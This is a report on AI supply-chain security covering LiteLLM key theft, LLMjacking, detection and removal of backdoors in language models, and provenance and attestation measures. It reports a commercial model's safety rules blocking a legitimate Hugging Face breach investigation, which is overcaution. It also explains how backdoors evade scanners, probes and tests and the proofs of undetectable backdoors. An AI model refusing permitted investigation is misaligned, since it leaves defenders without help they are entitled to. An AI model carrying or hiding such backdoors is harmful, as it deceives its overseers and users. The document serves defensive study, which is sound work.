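The case against broader secrecy is that it often hides from defenders what attackers already know or can easily find out. LiteLLM's popularity is public, so attackers can guess that it is a good target without a confidential list of suppliers. But the bank can't tell whether it has to change its keys until it knows whether its assistant's vendor uses LiteLLM. In October it would have had only a few hours to find out before the attacker began trying stolen logins.

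Concealment can also create false confidence. When LiteLLM removed the exposed file in May, the key became harder to find but still worked. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, the key still needed to be changed after the file was removed.

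Openness after a breach helps others respond correctly. On 21 and 22 October, LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had exploited a recently patched flaw and taken the tokens from logs. On 23 October it withdrew parts of that account and published the full sequence of events, starting with the key exposed in May. If it had kept its findings private, other companies might have kept guarding against the wrong cause. After the March attack, the stolen archive became known only in August, and some companies may still not know that it contains their passwords.

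Restrictions on models can also hinder defenders, as the investigation at Hugging Face shows. The company asked a commercial AI model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safety rules blocked the requests because the model could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the attack records from leaving the company. Looser rules would have helped Hugging Face but might also have helped attackers, so the case supports special access for verified investigators more than removing the rules. Hugging Face later joined an OpenAI programme that offers such access.

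These examples favour openness, but the sample is biased because it excludes breaches that companies successfully kept quiet. Publishing a weakness before anyone has repaired it can also cause new attacks. The better policy is probably to keep keys, weights and unused test questions secret, to delay technical details until a repair is available, and to tell customers promptly which suppliers and versions are affected.

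### Cloud hosts and governments

Cloud companies host models for developers and sell access to them, so an attacker with a stolen customer account may be able to use a model without breaking into the cloud company or the developer. Wiz links the October attacker's behaviour to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on stolen cloud accounts and leave the victims to pay. The model stays unchanged, but the requests appear under the victim's name. If the account has wider permissions, the intruder might also be able to read stored conversations or change the settings of the bank's assistant.

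This kind of theft dates back to at least 2024. In June of that year, the security company Permiso deliberately published a key to an account on Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that attackers tried the key within minutes. About 40 days later, they ran more than 75,000 requests in two days, mostly for sexual role-play with chatbots. Amazon had warned Permiso about the exposed key on the first day but did not apply its standard restrictions until 1 August, more than five weeks later.

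Amazon replied that its services had worked as designed and that Permiso had deliberately ignored good security practice. That is a fair reason not to treat the experiment as a flaw in Bedrock. But LiteLLM accidentally did the same thing two years later, when it noticed an exposed key and left it working. Automatically disabling exposed keys would stop some of these thefts, but it could also cut off a hospital or bank that was relying on one.

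Governments depend on many of the same tools as private companies. The Next Web reports that CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the European Union's institutions, attributed a breach of the European Commission to the campaign that compromised Trivy. A ministry has more reason than most customers to fear foreign intelligence services, so it might ask for its own copy of a model on computers with no connection to the internet. That would block many routes for stealing data or sending the model malicious instructions, but it would not remove a backdoor already in the weights, and security fixes would take longer to arrive. Outside researchers would also have more trouble examining the ministry's copy, and a government that regulates a model while relying on it may hesitate to publicise its flaws.

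## Can tests on a finished model reveal a hidden change?

An attacker who gets in through a supplier, a dataset or a stolen key may leave a backdoor in a model's weights. The bank could test the finished model before using it, or hire an evaluator to do so. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, are a poor way to find a backdoor, even though they are the obvious test.

### Why benchmarks miss it

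After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues had poisoned averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On ordinary command-line tasks, the finished agents issued the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples.

If a trigger appears in one of every million ordinary requests, a benchmark of 10,000 ordinary questions has about a 1% chance of containing it. Even if it did, one wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points. The trigger also may not cause a wrong answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a test model that answers the question as usual when the trigger is present, but adds a fact about whales after the first sentence.

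A tester could try every possible trigger instead. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of three-token triggers is

100,000³ = 10¹⁵.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take about 32,000 years. One trigger in Microsoft's experiments had eight tokens, which would make 10⁴⁰ possibilities.

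The search is easier if the model also reacts to part of the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that one token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model tested. If any one of three tokens were enough, a search would find one within 100,000 tries, which would take less than two minutes at the same speed. Other models needed more of the trigger, and an attacker can train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match it.

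There is no list of possible triggers to test if the trigger is a context. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style, and others that need several separate triggers at once. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the attackers in their 2028 story could use the second kind, so that the coding agent would misbehave only if it saw both an American codebase and a company name that never appears in the developer's own tests.

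### What the tester can see

In *black-box* testing, the tester sends the model inputs and studies its outputs. In *white-box* testing, the tester can also examine the weights and the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. The main methods differ in the access they need and in what they take for granted:

| Method | Access | What it assumes about the attack |
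|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | Its answers; some versions also retrain it | The model can describe the hidden behaviour, or shows it in response to questions the tester thinks of |
| Searching for the trigger | Usually the weights | The trigger is a short piece of text, or the tester already knows the harmful action |
| Reading activations | The activations while the model runs | The model processes inputs with the trigger in a recognisably different way |
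| Comparing with another model | The weights of both | The other model does not have the same backdoor |

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic showed how much testers' access to a model can matter. They trained a model with the hidden objective of giving whatever answers it predicted reward models would score highly, even where reward models are mistaken. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed.

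Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and the exercise did not show whether the weights or the data helped more. The objective also influenced ordinary answers, so the teams did not have to guess a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes audits of this kind as feasible but labour-intensive.

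Asking the model directly takes much less work, but a model may have a backdoor without being able to describe it. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state the trigger behind its harmful outputs. This requires permission to retrain the model, which a customer who can only use a closed model through its provider doesn't have. A model with a secret loyalty might also have learned to lie about it, so relying on its answers would be unwise.

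### Making a model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid the impossible search by getting the model to reveal some of its training data. Their scanner needs the weights but no clean copy of the model. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. Models often continue with text they memorised in fine-tuning, and poisoned examples tend to leak more than clean ones. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word.
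2. It looks for fragments that recur in the leaked text, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these fragments into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten best pieces and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to indicate a backdoor.

The score in the third step is, leaving out some corrections,

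L(x) = average over the questions of (γA + δH + ζD),

where x is the candidate trigger and γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term. A is the attention from the question to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the question. H is the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write next. D is the log-likelihood of the model's usual answer once the candidate is in place. A real trigger should make all three low, because the model processes it almost separately from the question and then writes the attacker's text with little hesitation.

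The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of six models that wrote insecure code. One of these triggers did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. A competing method, which requires the hidden behaviour to be known in advance, detected only five of the 12 Llama models with the fixed sentence, while the scanner detected ten.

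These are good results for one kind of backdoor. But the researchers planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, all through supervised fine-tuning, and finding no false alarms on 13 models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour holds only for the first three steps. The researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code in the fourth step, so somebody has to decide which kinds of harm to check for.

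The method also depends on the model having memorised its poison. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. Poison from pretraining might be even harder to extract, because the first step brings out chat examples, which look nothing like a web page in ordinary prose. Wen and colleagues' length trigger would leave no recurring string to find. The scanner also looks for a fall in the entropy of the model's output, but a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish should raise it. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to *fingerprint* a model, that is, to mark it so that its owner can recognise a copy.

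Qin, Hua and colleagues studied backdoors triggered by a context, such as a particular year, and assumed that the tester knows the harmful action but not what triggers it. Their methods find a shift in the model's activations that produces the action, then look for known concepts that resemble the shift. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the activations

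*Sleeper Agents* had shown that backdoors could survive safety training. Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a very simple tool could recognise when those models were about to misbehave. A *linear probe* looks for one direction in a model's activations. In its simplest form, the tester gives the model pairs of contrasting statements and calculates

d = average of h₊ − average of h₋, score(x) = h(x) · d,

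where h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two sides of each pair and h(x) those for a new input. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probes still reached an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen input with the trigger scored higher than one without it more than 99% of the time.

That figure applies to a narrower question than the bank's. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between finding a trigger and detecting when the model defects. Probes do only the second, so they can't help in a test before purchase unless one of the test inputs happens to contain the trigger.

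The bank could instead run a probe on every request, but this could produce too many false alarms. Suppose the probe catches 99% of requests with the trigger and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and the trigger appears once in a million requests. The bank would get about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger it caught. Automatically blocking the riskiest commands might still be worthwhile at that rate, but having people investigate every alarm would not.

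More elaborate tools have a similar limitation. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when triggered. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features. Some features identified triggered inputs almost perfectly, but the researchers had used the trigger to find them. These features did not necessarily control the change of language, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working.

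### Comparing two models

If a vendor fine-tuned the bank's assistant from a public model, a tester can look for differences between the two. Most of them will be harmless effects of the fine-tuning. Haselhorst and colleagues try to remove these by training the public model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They adjust its weights to minimise

average over the prompts x of Σₗ ‖hₗ(x; public) − hₗ(x; suspect)‖²,

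where hₗ(x) stands for the activations in layer l. The prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the public model learns to copy the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks at those where they still disagree most. The method doesn't need the exact trigger, because prompts on related subjects also cause some disagreement.

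The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts in this way and gave each ranking a score, which would be 1 if the groups most closely related to the backdoor came first. Four of the backdoors came from other teams:

| Backdoor | Related groups, of 518 | Score for the top ten | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed string brings out a fixed hostile sentence | 2 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Two lines of Shakespeare around a request unlock harmful answers | 4 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
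| A suffix unlocks harmful answers (first model) | 12 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| A suffix unlocks harmful answers (second model) | 12 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

Every score is above zero, so a tester who read only the top ten groups would have seen at least one related to the backdoor in each case. That is far better than chance, but the test was not entirely blind. Haselhorst and colleagues write that they built the prompts with no knowledge of the triggers. A language model did write the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, but the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers. They would expect any large collection to include such groups, but a real tester's might not.

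They also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. They report that the attacker could not hide the backdoor this way without weakening it.

Comparison works badly if the vendor's version inherited its backdoor from the public model, because both would then respond the same way even to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues' method helps because it can use a public model from another family, but a stranger's web pages could have poisoned both families.

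### Backdoors that somebody else planted

A contest in 2026 came closer to the bank's situation. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three versions of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 and in a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model. Contestants could download all the weights and request answers and activations from the large models online. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, Jane Street later reported that about 15 people had found the warm-up backdoor and three had solved the first large model. Nobody had fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

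*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the contestant zxsimon, describes three methods that failed, alongside what worked. Automated prompting found nothing. Linear probes reacted about as strongly to harmless but unusual strings as to real triggers. A method adapted from Microsoft's scanner also failed in a brief trial on the warm-up model, though this was not a full test of the scanner.

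Comparing weights was more productive. The warm-up model was a fine-tuned version of a public Qwen model, so zxsimon and a friend could exaggerate the difference between the two:

W = W_public + α (W_suspect − W_public).

With a suitable α above 1, the model wrote out the digits of the golden ratio in words even when the prompt was empty. This turned out to be the hidden output. An automatic search then found several inputs that produced it, and most contained words related to the real trigger.

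The same approach was much less reliable on the large models. It produced a candidate trigger and hidden output for each of the three, and two checks seemed to support them. Searches worked poorly when the outputs were swapped between models, and the original DeepSeek-V3 had no reliable triggers for any of the outputs. But the candidate for the first model, in which zxsimon had admitted having little confidence, does not match the official answer. The real trigger was a position in the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, and the model replied with the next position. The checks were reasonable, but they could not distinguish a planted backdoor from some other peculiarity of a fine-tuned model.

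tushard was misled in a different way. Asked to write a login function, the first large model normally wrote code that protected the passwords. When its standing instructions contained a greeting or a remark about the date, it wrote code that compared them unprotected. The effect was repeatable and dangerous, and it closely resembled the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, but it was not the one Jane Street had planted. A security team would want to know about it anyway. If the team had stopped there, though, it would have missed the real backdoor.

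Another contestant reports in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that white-box methods worked on some of the models after prompting had failed, which fits zxsimon's experience. The organisers of a separate public contest, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, say that all the published scanners they could run on their model missed its backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. Nobody else appears to have confirmed this.

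These contests are harder than a normal inspection in that the organisers designed the backdoors as puzzles, but easier in that the contestants knew there was something to find.

### What cryptographers have proved

Better tools might find more backdoors, but some backdoors are undetectable by any practical tool. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for certain classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company wants to be able to turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few insignificant digits in the application.

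"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains a classifier h̃ and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), where the two possible answers are 1 and −1. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell h̃ from an honestly trained classifier. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

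The first theorem covers black-box testing and applies to any classifier h. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company splits each input into a main part m and some insignificant digits z, and adds a signature check:

h̃(m, z) = the company's chosen answer if z is a valid signature of m, and h(m, z) otherwise.

Finding an input on which h̃ and h differ would amount to forging a signature. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. A bank that inspected the weights might still notice the signature check, even though it could not forge a signature that would pass.

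The second theorem covers white-box testing but applies to a much narrower class of models. One type is a small network that uses *random Fourier features*:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

The vectors gᵢ are random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The company secretly draws the gᵢ from a special distribution, so that every gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half for a secret vector k. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(t + π) = −cos t, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

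The bank could not detect this even with all the weights and the training data. Telling the doctored gᵢ from truly random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The company can even follow the agreed training procedure exactly, on the bank's own data, because it tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof for another network with one hidden layer, based on a different hard problem.

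The theorems prove that a skilled attacker can build undetectable backdoors in certain models, but not that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable. A less careful attacker may still leave traces, as in the 36 models that Microsoft's scanner caught. The white-box proof requires the gᵢ to stay as the company drew them, whereas training a language model is a long process that adjusts nearly all its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive such training. The proof also requires the attacker to control the random numbers, which someone who only publishes web pages cannot do. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in this strong sense.

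The black-box theorem is harder to dismiss, because someone who controls a finished language model could presumably add a comparable check to it, and then no practical number of test questions would reveal the backdoor. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to ask for the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the white-box construction in code and tests it statistically, on the grounds that a proof of undetectability matters only if practitioners know when it applies.

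### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A tester who can't find a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method for classifiers that runs the model on many copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the original and altered inputs get nearly the same result. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

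Even in theory, fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a hidden change. Anyone can provably rebuild a neural network, at roughly the same size, so that it gives exactly the same answers but standard training leaves it unchanged. However, a customer who fine-tuned such a model and saw no effect would have reason to be suspicious.

Work on language models has been more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. Other proposals look for features that backdoors share. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a second backdoor, on the theory that it shares internal mechanisms with the unknown one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*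 (2026) explores whether unlearning some backdoors also helps remove others whose triggers are unknown.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove backdoors with adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this made the backdoors harder to detect. Adversarial training can teach a model to ignore inputs that merely resemble the trigger and respond only to the exact one, so later tests find less misbehavior even though the backdoor still works.

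A customer also has no direct way to tell whether a removal method has worked. Researchers test the model with the trigger before and after treatment, but these methods are meant for customers who do not know the trigger and so cannot run that test.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the bank thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed output, and a 1% chance that it has one of some other kind. It runs Microsoft's scanner and finds nothing. If the scanner catches 88% of the first kind, none of the second, and never raises a false alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

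P(fixed kind | clean result) = 0.01 × 0.12 / (0.98 + 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.12) ≈ 0.12%

P(other kind | clean result) = 0.01 / (0.98 + 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.12) ≈ 1.01%.

The chance of the first kind has fallen to about an eighth of what it was, but the chance of the second has hardly changed, so the total risk drops only from 2% to about 1.1%. Running the same scanner again would help very little, because it would probably miss the same backdoors. A different method, such as comparing the model with a public one, would reduce the risk further if it caught some of the backdoors the scanner misses.

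The 88% figure is too optimistic when the attacker is capable, because it comes from backdoors that nobody had designed to escape the scanner. A capable attacker would try published scanners on a doctored model before releasing it. Even without such preparation, BadBone escaped most of the scanners that Yang and colleagues tried on it. A clean result is therefore good evidence that no careless attacker has tampered with the model using a familiar method, but much weaker evidence that an intelligence agency hasn't.

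## Must every stage be assured, and what would that take?

Tests on a finished model cannot rule out a backdoor, so the bank may also want to know how its assistant was built and who has handled it since. *Assurance* is evidence, which others can check, that nobody has infiltrated a model or that the harm would be limited if someone did. RAND calls for such evidence from every part of the lifecycle. Its guide lists 15 groups of security controls and repeats 11 of them in all four phases. Following it would take a lot of work, which needs a good justification.

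### The argument

The case rests on four premises:

1. Attackers can get in at every stage.
2. Some of the changes they make survive the later stages.
3. Tests on the finished model miss some of those changes.
4. The model's use feeds back into training, so a late problem in one version can become an early problem in the next.

If these claims are true, checking one stage is not enough to assure the whole model. Finding no problems in the training data does not protect against an intruder who replaces the weights a month later. A check at the end comes after every possible change but misses some of them.

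The first premise is best supported for suppliers and their software, where real attacks have occurred, and least supported for retirement, where it rests on reasoning about old keys and abandoned names. The second premise requires only that some changes survive. The command-line backdoor of Hu and colleagues did, although the planted opinions in Graf's experiment nearly vanished. There is no general survival rate to put in a formula. The third premise is probably the strongest, since both experiments and proofs show the limits of final tests.

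The fourth premise is the weakest. Banerjee and Aarne also warn about dishonest user ratings, but they cite no measurement of the effect. The conclusion holds without this premise because the first three apply even to a single version. Because of the feedback loop, a developer also has to check what it learns from its customers.

None of this shows that every stage deserves the same effort.

### What eight small risks add up to

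Suppose each of the eight stages in Natanzi and Tang's lifecycle has an independent 2% chance of an infiltration that nobody detects. The 2% is an illustration, not an estimate. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 14.9%.

If the developer makes one stage perfect, the chance that at least one of the other seven is compromised is 1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 13.2%. Halving the risk at all eight stages would lower the overall chance to 1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%, and may well cost less than making any single stage perfect.

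Real stages are not independent. Batzolis and colleagues describe an intruder who takes over the system that automatically builds and releases new versions, and who can then insert a poisoned model, alter the test records so that the model seems to have passed, switch off the filters on its answers and silence the alerts. The chance of at least one infiltration would be only 2% if the eight stages always failed together like this and 16% if no two ever did, so the 15% is close to the worst case.

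Dependence makes one check less likely to catch what another misses, even though it looks beneficial in that sum. Suppose a poisoned model has to get past two checks that each miss 10% of such models. If the checks are independent, it passes both 1% of the time. If the same intruder controls both, the second check adds nothing. Separate checks are worthwhile only if different people run them, on different systems, with different keys.

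The risks are also unequal, so one could object that all the money should go to the weakest stage. Suppose one stage has a 10% risk of infiltration and the other seven have 1% each. The total risk is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.99⁷ ≈ 16.1%. Making the weakest stage perfectly secure cuts this to 6.8%, while securing one of the others cuts it only to 15.3%. The objection is therefore right about where the next dollar should go, at least if every stage costs the same to fix and an infiltration does equal harm at each.

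This argument is a less convincing reason to ignore the other stages. Nobody knows the real percentages, and a developer has to look at all eight stages to find the weakest. And once the developer secures the easiest way in, a determined attacker will try the next easiest, which raises that stage's risk above the 1% in the sum.

### Is a clean history worth the effort?

A sceptic could accept the argument and still prefer to spend the money on containment. The bank cannot inspect years of web pages, but it can restrict what its assistant is allowed to do. These restrictions help against a backdoor introduced at any stage, including a stage that nobody recorded, and against a model that misbehaves by accident. Containment is probably the better choice for a customer who can afford only one measure.

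Containment, though, limits what an assistant does much better than what it writes. The bank bought the assistant to write code, and a subtle flaw in that code escapes containment as soon as a programmer accepts the code. Banerjee and Aarne, who support containment, call it the least developed of their four approaches. The software that enforces the limits can also be infiltrated, as in the example from Batzolis and colleagues, so the bank would still need assurance for the deployment stage.

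Another objection is that the known incidents are mostly ordinary security failures. Stolen and forgotten keys made the LiteLLM attacks possible, and none of the incidents described so far involved a confirmed backdoor in a commercial model. On this evidence, developers should revoke old keys before buying specialized hardware.

That seems right as a matter of priorities. But backdoors are built to stay hidden, so known incidents probably undercount them, and no one can say by how much. Ordinary theft can also be the first step of an attack on a model. Someone used a publishing key to release a malicious version of LiteLLM, and the same kind of key at a model developer would let an attacker release doctored weights. Expiring keys and signed releases help against both.

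### Recording where the data came from

A developer can begin its records when it collects the data. For each web page, it stores the address, the date and a hash of the text. For each generated example, it records the model that wrote it, which matters because of subliminal learning. At every later step, such as filtering, it adds an entry with hashes of the inputs and outputs. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* calls the history of datasets, transformations and resulting models *lineage*. It uses *provenance* for a broader record that also covers the machines involved and includes signatures on inputs and outputs.

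The hashes reveal any edit made after the page was crawled, but not poisoning that was already there. The developer's record is still useful once somebody discovers the problem. For example, with good records, Mercor's customers could work out which of their models had been trained on Mercor's data.

Such records would be necessary even with filtering. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the planted text would still be only about 0.0003% of the total.

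Storage is the main cost if the developer also wants a complete history of the weights. A model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 training steps would take 20 petabytes. Saving only every thousandth step would take an affordable 20 terabytes but leave 999 steps unrecorded between snapshots. Banerjee and Aarne say a scalable solution needs more research.

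### Signing the files

A developer signs a model by applying a secret key to a hash of its files, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a framework for signing software, combines signatures with a public log, which makes it harder for someone who steals the key to use it unnoticed.

The signature covers only the files the developer includes. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers commonly sign just part of a release, such as the weights, and leave out templates and settings files. Fogel and colleagues hid their instructions in such a template. Signing the whole release and checking it whenever the model runs would close this gap, but developers rarely do so on open model sites.

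Model signing is a mature technology, and producers have begun to adopt it. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but customers must still set up their servers to check the signature when they download a model. Without that check, the signature does not protect the bank. Red Hat ships a tool to perform the check.

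Many people also run a file that the original developer never signed. The developer signs the full-size weights, somebody else compresses them, and the user downloads the compressed copy. The person who compressed the weights can sign the copy, but that signature shows only who published it. To confirm that the copy is faithful to the original, an outsider has to repeat the compression and get the same file, bit for bit.

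*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Two contained no weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to rebuild its file, partly because the format has no field for the compiler and its settings.

Their attempts to rebuild files from four of the repositories were more encouraging. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the most common compressed format. They then supplied two missing details: whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which changes the rounding, and how strongly to compress each part of certain models. With these, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on standard x86 processors. Using one fixed compiler setting everywhere raised perplexity by 0.06%, so it looks possible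 to close this gap with little loss in model quality. In Debian, a free operating system, outsiders can already rebuild over 96% of the software packages exactly.

An exact rebuild shows that nobody tampered with the compression, but it does not detect whether an attacker prepared the full-size weights to become harmful when compressed normally.

### Letting the hardware vouch for the training

A signature on a file does not show how the file came about. A *trusted execution environment* can help with that. It is a part of a processor that keeps a program and its data separate from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, used one to vouch for the training of language models:

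1. The processor starts a protected virtual machine and hashes the software in it.
2. The software hashes each training example as it reads it. It combines the hashes in a way that gives the same result in any order, because training usually shuffles the data.
3. It trains the model with a graphics processor (GPU) that has similar protection.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the hashes of the program, the data and the finished model.
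5. A customer or regulator checks the signature against the chip makers' keys and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

This is called *attestation*. On an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, it added less than 11% overhead to common operations. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure already support such GPUs, so a vendor could plausibly use the method for fine-tuning.

Pretraining a leading model is harder, because it takes thousands of GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) judged the technology suitable for checks on a single GPU but not for whole training runs. That judgment is already partly out of date. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes newer systems that also encrypt the links between several GPUs, though these systems are still much smaller than a training cluster. If only the main processor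 is protected, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) suggests running the heavy calculation on ordinary GPUs and repeating random parts of it inside the protected area.

The hardware can also fail. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the protections of all three major chip makers. The attacker must place a small device between a memory chip and its socket and control the operating system. Most outsiders can't do this, but a developer that owns its machines could do both to deceive its customers. *PAL\*M* explicitly excludes physical attacks. Attestation is therefore more convincing if the developer rents the machines from a cloud company that has no reason to help it cheat.

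### Proving which data went in

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a verification method that needs no special chips. The developer gives an inspector a transcript of the training, consisting of the data, the code and regular snapshots of the weights. The inspector then checks whether this data could have produced these weights.

The developer first has to compute the random seed for training from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single example would change both, so the developer cannot easily invent a second dataset afterwards that fits the same snapshots.

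The inspector's main test relies on the fact that a model remembers recent examples best. For an example d and a snapshot W, the test measures

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

where the loss is high when the model predicts a text badly. M should jump at the first snapshot after the model trained on d. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped the example or faked the snapshot. Testing 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computing cost of the training. The inspector can also look for unusually large changes between snapshots and repeat the training for any suspicious stretch.

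In experiments on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, these checks exposed snapshots spliced together from two training runs and snapshots calculated without training. They also detected undeclared data, but only in fairly large amounts. The smallest addition they were shown to detect was 5% of the data in one of the 18 intervals between snapshots, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues contained 420,000 tokens, nearly 60 times fewer. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data during training.

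The method is meant to catch a developer who lies about its data. If an honest developer trains on a web page that a stranger has poisoned, the declared dataset includes that page and the proof still succeeds.

The inspector also has to see the data and weights, which most developers would refuse to share. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggested running the checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs instead let a developer prove mathematically that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it, and the customer does not have to trust a chip maker.

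Their drawback is that they are slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that speed, a vendor could prove 3,000 steps in four to nine days on one GPU, which a bank might consider worth paying for. A thousandfold slowdown is not feasible for pretraining.

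Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, therefore prove how well the finished model scores on texts chosen by an auditor, which takes less computation. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the parts of the calculation they covered took 131 seconds to prove. The developer cannot fake this test, but it is again a test of the finished model, and it will miss a backdoor unless the auditor's texts contain the trigger.

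### Components, approvals, updates and retirement

A less technical measure is a component list, or AI *bill of materials*, which names the base model, datasets and software libraries in a product. When news of the October attack on LiteLLM broke, such a list would have shown the bank at once whether its assistant contained the library. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate lists for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. The required fields were always complete, but details specific to AI, such as a model's limitations and safety risks, were often sparse or missing. The tool could only collect what publishers had written, so the study measures their documentation, not how many of them issue such lists.

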